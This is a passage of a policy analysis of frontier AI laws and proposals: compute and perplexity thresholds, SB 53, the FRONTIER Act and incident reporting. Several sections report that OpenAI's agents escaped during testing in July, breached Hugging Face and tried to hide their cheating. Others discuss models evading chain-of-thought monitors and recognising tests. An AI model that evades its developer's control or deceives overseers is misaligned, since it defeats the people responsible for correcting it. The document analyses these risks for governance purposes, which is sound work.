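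The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against voluntary coordination than against a statute. A legal pause would not require the firms to agree among themselves, and Casar was equally scornful of commitments that companies set according to their own appetite for risk. Existing law suits only some of the threats. Hacking is already a crime and selling an unsafe product can already lead to a lawsuit, so for harms of that size an energetic prosecutor may do more good than a new department. Even there the fit is imperfect, because the federal hacking statute depends on a person's intent, and in the July incident the agents acted against their instructions. Liability is useless against extinction because compensation and punishment come after the harm, when nobody would be left to sue.

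On November 12, Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation, and other nonprofits tried to get around that limit by suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

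California's Unfair Competition Law offers a remedy suited to a threat of extinction. A private plaintiff cannot win damages under it, but a court can order a business to stop what it is doing. If the court granted the request and the five defendants obeyed, they would train no more frontier models. Their competitors in China and elsewhere would continue, as they would under any domestic ban. The order would be somewhat narrower than such a ban because it would not bind American companies outside the case.

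Getting such an order is the harder problem. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a catastrophe that has not happened has not caused any such loss. Organisations may be able to meet this requirement, because the state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that money an association diverts to fighting a practice can count as a loss. The judge would still have to decide, based on warnings from the people who build frontier models, that building one is an unfair business practice.

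## Do limits on computing power and prediction scores track the danger?

A statute has to describe the companies it binds in terms an official can check. A model's power to do harm is hard to check, so legislators pick something measurable that tends to rise with it. The pause in Sanders's ban on superintelligence depends on how many operations a developer uses in training. OpenAI has proposed a different measure, a score for how well a model predicts text.

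Limits on computing power and limits on prediction scores can both fail to track the danger. Developers may find a way to build a dangerous model that stays under the limit, or the limit may catch large models that are harmless. The mismatch can also grow every year, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing power. Once the rule no longer covers the feared model, it fails the full-obedience test, even if its other clauses are sound.

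### Counting operations

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate the compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, because training takes about two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to work out a correction. Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months.

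The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The count includes everything the developer does before release to make the model more capable, including generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). California's SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns a reward as the model attempts tasks) or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same threshold as SB 53, and amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing it brought it close to the California law. Llama 3.1 is therefore above the European threshold and below both American thresholds.

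Many much stronger models also seem to fall below the limit on computing power. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had long assumed far higher numbers, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). In many cases the true number was well below 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

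How many of these models fall outside the American laws depends on what Anthropic counted. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute for a single training run. In the same account, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, lists RL and synthetic data beside experiments as work that still uses huge amounts of compute, so the figure may leave some of that work out. Suppose a model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text, and another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in RL. If Anthropic counted only pretraining, this model would fit its description, but the total under California's SB 53 would be 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the law would apply. If Anthropic counted every stage, most of its 2026 models are outside both state laws.

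Any Claude model trained with between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations exceeds the European threshold. One trained with much less might not, but the European Commission can still designate it on other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users. California's law, SB 53, has no such provision. A single model above 10<sup>26</sup> makes Anthropic a "frontier developer" and keeps it bound to publish a safety framework, but the report that SB 53 requires at each release covers only models that are themselves above the threshold. A company that kept every training run below 10<sup>26</sup> would have no duties under the act, and Kaplan thinks a developer could one day stay at the frontier that way, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research.

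Estimates of efficiency gains support him. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in December 2026. Anthropic has urged legislators since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>. That would bring many of the missing models back under the law without burdening small firms, because SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But if the trend continues, a tenfold cut would offset only about fifteen months of efficiency gains, so the threshold would have to be lowered repeatedly. The European Commission can change its own threshold,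 but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature.

### Scoring predictions

Perplexity is a measure of what training produces, whereas compute is a measure of what goes in. Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that did come next and takes the negative natural logarithm. The result is the *loss* on that token. If the model gave the right token a probability of 80 percent, the loss is 0.22, and if it gave 10 percent, the loss is 2.30. *Perplexity* is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the average loss over the whole text:

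average loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / N

perplexity = *e*<sup>average loss</sup>

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, their average is 0.767, and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, predicting this text is about as hard for the model as picking among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

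In November, OpenAI published prediction losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These numbers are logarithms, although some news reports called them perplexities. A perplexity below 1 would need probabilities above 100 percent. If they are natural logarithms per token, the perplexities are 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. These small differences compound over longer text. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the true text a probability about ten billion (*e*<sup>23</sup>) times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

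A better score does not always mean more correct answers. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) includes a proof that choosing by perplexity will not always select the more accurate of two models. Imagine ten questions with two possible answers each. One model gets nine right, assigning the correct answer a probability of 99 percent each time, but on the tenth it assigns the correct answer only 1 percent. Its average loss is 0.47. A less confident model gets eight right, assigning the correct answer 75 percent each time, and assigns it 40 percent on the two it misses. Its average loss is 0.41, so it has the better perplexity despite getting fewer answers right.

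### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use prediction scores to decide together when to stop. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or (equivalently) compress a very large body of data. The essay appeared on November 22, after the evaluation nonprofit METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic and a mathematician there had just used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many experts took both as signs of approaching recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without people, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*.

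In the central paragraph, which Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of auditing models to degrade, and models to become more aware of when they are being trained or tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety arguments made for them, by the time anyone first uses one. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

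There may not be much time to agree on a limit. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model. That is nearly halfway from Astra's score to the top of the window. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

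OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it. They warn that even if developers align an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

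OpenAI wants to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with a limit that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity would serve as the shared measure because OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post does not specify the first limit, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The proposal is therefore still an outline, without a specific rule for laboratories to follow.

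### Amodei's speed limit

When Pachocki writes of shared safety measures, he links to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Amodei (2026), the head of OpenAI's main rival. Amodei lists the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption, and adds that a commercial race makes them more acute. He thinks investing in prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must also improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably.

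Slowing capability gains would give people more time to address all the threats on that list, but it would not remove any of them. Cyberattacks and economic disruption can also come from models already on the market. Slowing fits loss of control best, provided developers use the time to learn how to oversee stronger systems.

The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes some steps that Anthropic is taking on its own. The company has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights (the files that contain a model's parameters). It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). This waiting period acts directly on recursive self-improvement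 because it delays the step in which one model helps build the next. Two weeks is short, but to apply the rule, Anthropic only has to judge whether a model is new and at the frontier, without estimating its capabilities any further.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan proposed by the company that is winning. The objection applies equally to OpenAI, which prefers a measure it already tracks on its own data.

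### Strong models with unremarkable scores

Anthropic had declined to publish its models' losses until December 4, when Kaplan released them in a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment. He calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes shared measures, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

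The most serious problem with using loss to track danger is that developers measure it before reinforcement learning (RL) begins, and RL has produced much of the recent progress. The table lists pretraining losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The numbers are Kaplan's, as reported by 机器之心 and Faisal.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
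|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than the nearly three-years-older GPT-4, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from stages after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, so the measure looks more useful now than it would have in 2025.

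The table also shows why nobody can set one number for every company. Claude's losses are less than a third of OpenAI's because each laboratory uses its own data and units. Even on the same text, scores per token depend on how a model divides words. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 90 on a passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day of Pachocki's essay, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, and OpenAI staff answered that it is easy to correct for. They are right about the tokens, since a tester can report loss per character instead, but laboratories would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

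The second drawback is that a developer could easily make its prediction score look worse with little harm to the finished product, for instance by changing how it winds down the last phase of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Customers pay for ability rather than a low pretraining loss, so a company that wanted a weaker capability score would have to sell a worse model or lie about it, and Kaplan expects auditors to catch lies more easily.

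Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories toward more RL. They could take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder on tasks with rewards, or even move ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where the cap would not count it. He thinks this would be more dangerous, because Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. For evidence he compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. The score for misaligned behavior fell as the pretrained model grew stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable was also the model most aware of being tested, which may explain some of its good behavior. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and his argument about incentives is stronger and does not depend on it.

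### What an early warning is worth

Loss is still useful as what Kaplan calls "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A very low loss is good evidence that a model is powerful, so overseers can use it to choose which models to examine. They can't assume the others are safe, because a high loss is no evidence that a model is weak.

How well a loss limit would work also depends on which of OpenAI's threats it is meant to prevent. Pachocki fears that models will outgrow the tools people use to monitor them, and loss is linked fairly directly to that danger. OpenAI has found that as models' loss falls, they can finish more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that finding but expects monitors to improve along with the models. Altman and Brockman fear a gap between AI and people, and RL can widen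 that gap while loss stays constant. Every step toward the disaster they fear could still happen even if all laboratories obeyed a limit on loss alone. Preventing those steps would depend on the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, which OpenAI has not specified.

A crude trigger is attractive partly because it can be measured early. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the claim against the number of chips and the hours they ran. The EU relies on this when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10<sup>25</sup>. Loss is available later, at the end of pretraining, but that is still before the RL stage that may give a model dangerous habits. Loss is also a single number, and models do not reach a maximum score on it as they do on ordinary tests. A METR employee whom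 Mowshowitz quotes doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing, but prefers it to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

How accurate a threshold must be depends on what happens when a model crosses it. A false alarm under SB 53 means some paperwork for a company, so legislators could set a low threshold and let any of several measures bring a model under the law. A false alarm under a ban could shut down a harmless project, and a missed model could be the one that people fear. Compute or loss can reasonably trigger an inspection, but either would be a poor choice as the only safeguard against a laboratory building a forbidden model.

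### Other things to measure

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models. One is a capability index of the kind in the table. To build the original, Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, much as chess ratings work for players and puzzles. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(capability − difficulty)</sup>)

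where *s* is how sharply scores rise on that test. With *s* at 1, a model 2 units above a test's difficulty scores 88 percent and one 5 units above scores 99 percent. Beyond that, the test can hardly tell strong models apart, so the researchers stitched together about 40 tests of varying difficulty to compare some 200 models.

An index like this would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, which is what a limit on capability needs. But it inherits the faults of its tests. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and scores vary with how a tester runs the model. The index is also available only after the model exists, which can be too late, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in July. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure.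 Kaplan would therefore add direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. These are closer to the threat he names than any general score. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, which would be useful to a legislature but slow for a laboratory whose models are already helping to build the next ones.

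A rule can also apply to the company instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that a developer's characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, should trigger regulation. Accountants already audit such figures, and a company whose training runs become cheaper stays above the threshold if it spends the savings on research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the size of one run is an increasingly poor guide to a model. A company's total spending on experiments, synthetic data and training may therefore track its progress much better than the size of its largest run does.

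A revenue threshold is a weaker version of the same idea. SB 53's threshold of $500 million would exempt a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything from the heavier duties, however advanced its models. A spending threshold would cover that laboratory but still miss a small group that downloads a capable model or copies a stolen one. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed had a different spending test, which covered only models whose compute cost more than $100 million. Because that test applied to each model separately, efficiency gains would have weakened it just as they weaken a limit on the number of computing operations.

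In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman goes further and argues that limits on models are the wrong tool for pacing. Like Belrose, he expects better methods to accumulate while the limit is in force. He would rather cap compute or require a delay before deployment.

The remaining option is to embed outside evaluators in the laboratories, where they can consider all the evidence together. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to doing this. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, staff from several independent organisations would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. They could examine models before release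 and notice dangers that legislators had not anticipated.

METR's work at Anthropic this autumn is an early example of outside evaluation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk and disclose that the company had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Kahn adds that METR was not allowed to compare the compute going to capabilities research with the compute going to safety. Anthropic's new plan would make that comparison possible if evaluators really see how the company allocates compute. Under the plan, they would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the numbers, so the company would still decide whether to stop a training run.

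## Do laws on the most advanced AI models act on the catastrophes they name?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have stopped companies from deciding alone whether a dangerous model was fit for release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which names similar catastrophes but mainly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents.

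### From a shutdown duty to a published plan

SB 1047 dealt with "critical harms", which included a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that killed many people. They also included "mass casualties or at least five hundred million dollars" of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes how SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model has to contribute by giving expert-level help with such a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 is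 therefore the more explicit of the two about loss of control.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model.

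The shutdown duty only partly addresses loss of control. A developer that can stop every copy of a model can end an incident once it knows about it, but the bill covered only the copies the developer controlled. It would not have covered copies that a model had made of itself on someone else's servers, or copies that users had downloaded. Someone also has to notice that the model needs to be shut down. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any point in July 2026, but took nearly two weeks to discover what they had done.

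The ban on unreasonably risky releases went further. If a company's tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company would have had to fix the model or not release it. That would have interrupted the path to a bioweapon at the step where the model helps. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, regardless of their use, and could give the public "a false sense of security".

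The shutdown duty does not appear in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules. It reappeared in Congress in 2026, when Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced a bipartisan "kill switch" bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network supports the bill, comparing it to the brakes that let cars go fast.

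SB 53 also lacks the bar on risky releases and the compulsory audit. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish the results of its risk assessments. According to the National Law Review, developers must now report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

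None of this requires a particular level of safety. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis of an earlier draft that developers would have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but would not have to meet any particular standard.

### How disclosure is supposed to prevent harm

A published document can help stop a terrorist or an escaped model only by changing what the developer does, which takes several steps. (1) The company publishes what it tests for, what results would make it act, and what it found. (2) Researchers, journalists, rivals and officials compare the plan with good practice, and the company's conduct with the plan. (3) Customers, investors and staff pressure the company, or the attorney general sues it for breaking a commitment. (4) The company adds a safeguard, delays a release or tightens its security,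 which is the only step that directly affects the chain of events leading to the catastrophe.

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had breached its published framework by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Without the framework, the watchdog would have had no commitments to judge the release against. But OpenAI had chosen those commitments, and a violation is harder to show when a company promises less.

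AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is fair for safeguards whose value nobody has yet established, but it is weaker when a company already knows that its model is dangerous, because transparency alone doesn't require the company to act.

Against misuse, these laws are weakest in enforcement. Outsiders can test a public model by trying to get past its safeguards or asking it for forbidden help, so scrutiny works tolerably well. But if they find that the model gives real help with a pathogen, the attorney general can sue over a broken promise only if the company's framework promised to withhold such a model. Bad publicity may move a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but an attacker needs only one capable model whose developer doesn't care about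 publicity.

Disclosure tends to fail at the start for loss of control, because a developer can publish only what it has noticed. A model with an unintended aim may behave well in every test the developer reports. Outsiders cannot test a model that is still inside the laboratory, and the public report is not due until release. Developers send summaries about internal use earlier, but these go confidentially to the emergency office, so nobody outside government can check them against other evidence.

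### Who checks the promises

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out the main objections. SB 53 holds companies to their commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check whether they keep them. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, which drew from the tobacco industry the lesson that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

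Verification alone would not be enough, because an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its plan even if the plan required almost nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies in a model already on the market. The developer can also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. The group therefore wants a federal agency with power to set standards, change which companies the law covers, and respond to emergencies.

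*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes a case for disclosure laws that doesn't depend on their preventing much at first. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Heavy regulation may then be necessary, and only the federal government could carry it out. An agency can't acquire the expertise in a few months, so Bullock thinks it should start with something manageable, such as reading safety frameworks and licensing auditors.

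This is an argument for building federal capacity, so it lends only limited support to California's SB 53. Bullock admires the state laws as a foundation but thinks that Illinois, even at its best, has a small fraction of the federal government's ability to run a complex programme. He does not dispute that thin frameworks such as xAI's can satisfy SB 53. He and Americans for Responsible Innovation want much the same remedy, an agency able to turn disclosure into a standard. Bullock would accept an imperfect agency sooner, provided the law that created it did not do too much damage elsewhere.

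Officials also have to want to use the capacity they have. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the federal schemes now under discussion, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. A department whose officials are reluctant could receive years of incident reports and learn little from them.

### The escape that California's law did not cover

Incident reporting should help most with loss of control, since officials would hear about a small failure before a large one. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the same reason for reporting, that governments need to know about an incident in time to step in before it becomes a catastrophe.

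SB 53's definition of an incident makes it harder to act before a catastrophe. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but by then the catastrophe has happened. The remaining category, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, requires no injury, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

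State laws may not have required OpenAI to report its July escape, though the company disclosed it anyway. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" that the breach of Hugging Face triggered reporting under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the California rules. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident".

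A lawyer could argue, however, that the agents deceived their developer outside any test of deception, because they tried to hide their cheating and the exercise tested their ability to complete an assignment. Even so, a reporting duty that depends on winning this argument will not produce prompt reports. The escape is close to the threat that SB 53 names, a model evading its developer's control. The mismatch comes from a few words about bodily injury, which a legislature could easily change. OpenAI publicly asked California for a stronger law in August, a month after the escape, according to Fortune (2026).

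### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, a version that invites comments before anyone introduces a bill. Much of it covers subjects such as schools, jobs data and research computing. Its rules for frontier models resemble those in SB 53, but add federal auditors.

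According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the bill's heavier duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who would have to publish frameworks and safety reports and notify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models. The bill would turn CAISI into something close to a regulator and authorise $100 million a year for it. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the published documents, which would close the loophole for frameworks that meet every formal requirement but contain nothing of substance.

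The auditors, called independent verification organisations, would need a licence from CAISI. Illinois's audit law leaves the developer to choose and pay the auditor, and it covers competence and accepted practice only in general terms. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. With a federal licence, CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licence of an auditor who approved everything.

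An auditor would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own plan. Judging adequacy would address SB 53's greatest weakness against misuse, but Bullock could not find a clear consequence for failing the audit. CAISI could punish a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired one and shared its records might be free to ignore the advice. A company could then comply fully and still sell a model whose safeguards against bioweapons the auditor had found inadequate.

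The draft's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees who report a violation of federal law, but developing a dangerous model may be legal. An engineer could lose her job for telling the government that a model has an unintended aim the company's tests missed.

In exchange for these duties, the draft would block for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Bullock. Some commentators think this would displace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning,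 a court could strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but he would vote against it as written. He worries less about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable. A modest federal law could block those stronger rules while setting no penalty for a failed audit.

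### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced only the core of the draft, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill no longer had several of the draft's gaps. The House referred it to two committees that day and had taken no further action by early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

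The biggest improvement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is its definition of an incident. Developers must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights whether or not anyone is harmed. They must also report "loss of control of such model", a clause that doesn't mention injury. Deception of the developer is reportable on much the same terms as in California. The developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and must state whether the model was in internal use.

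Here the duty matches the threat, because the bill names evasion of a developer's control as a route to catastrophe and requires developers to report a loss of control without waiting for a catastrophe. A July escape would very probably qualify, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and a company might argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off. Even with full compliance, the report would have come nearly two weeks and three days after the escape, because OpenAI took that long to notice. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, though perhaps soon enough to help the next target.

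A report has no effect until someone acts on it, and FRONTIER provides for such action through emergency orders, which answer another of the complaints about SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

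The Secretary's power to step in early depends on how a court reads an odd definition. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be a year away. That reading would allow an order against a model that had begun to deceive its developers but had not yet hurt anybody. A judge who gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning would make the Secretary wait until the harm was close, and a model able to hide its actions might have finished them by then.

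The Secretary's power to act is also discretionary, so the Secretary could read about an escape and do nothing without anyone violating FRONTIER. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but continuous assessment by licensed auditors applies only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $9 billion over that period would have a yearly compliance audit instead. FRONTIER covers only developers above a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the department could raise but not lower, even though efficiency gains allow dangerous models to be built with fewer operations.

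The bill is slightly clearer than the draft about the consequences of shortcomings that are serious but not imminent. The auditor reports at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do within 14 days, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether that is enough within another seven. The Commerce Department receives the exchange. The bill lists penalties for failing to hire an auditor, give access, reply or publish, but none specifically for failing to correct a shortcoming. It does tell the department to write rules on when correction becomes mandatory.

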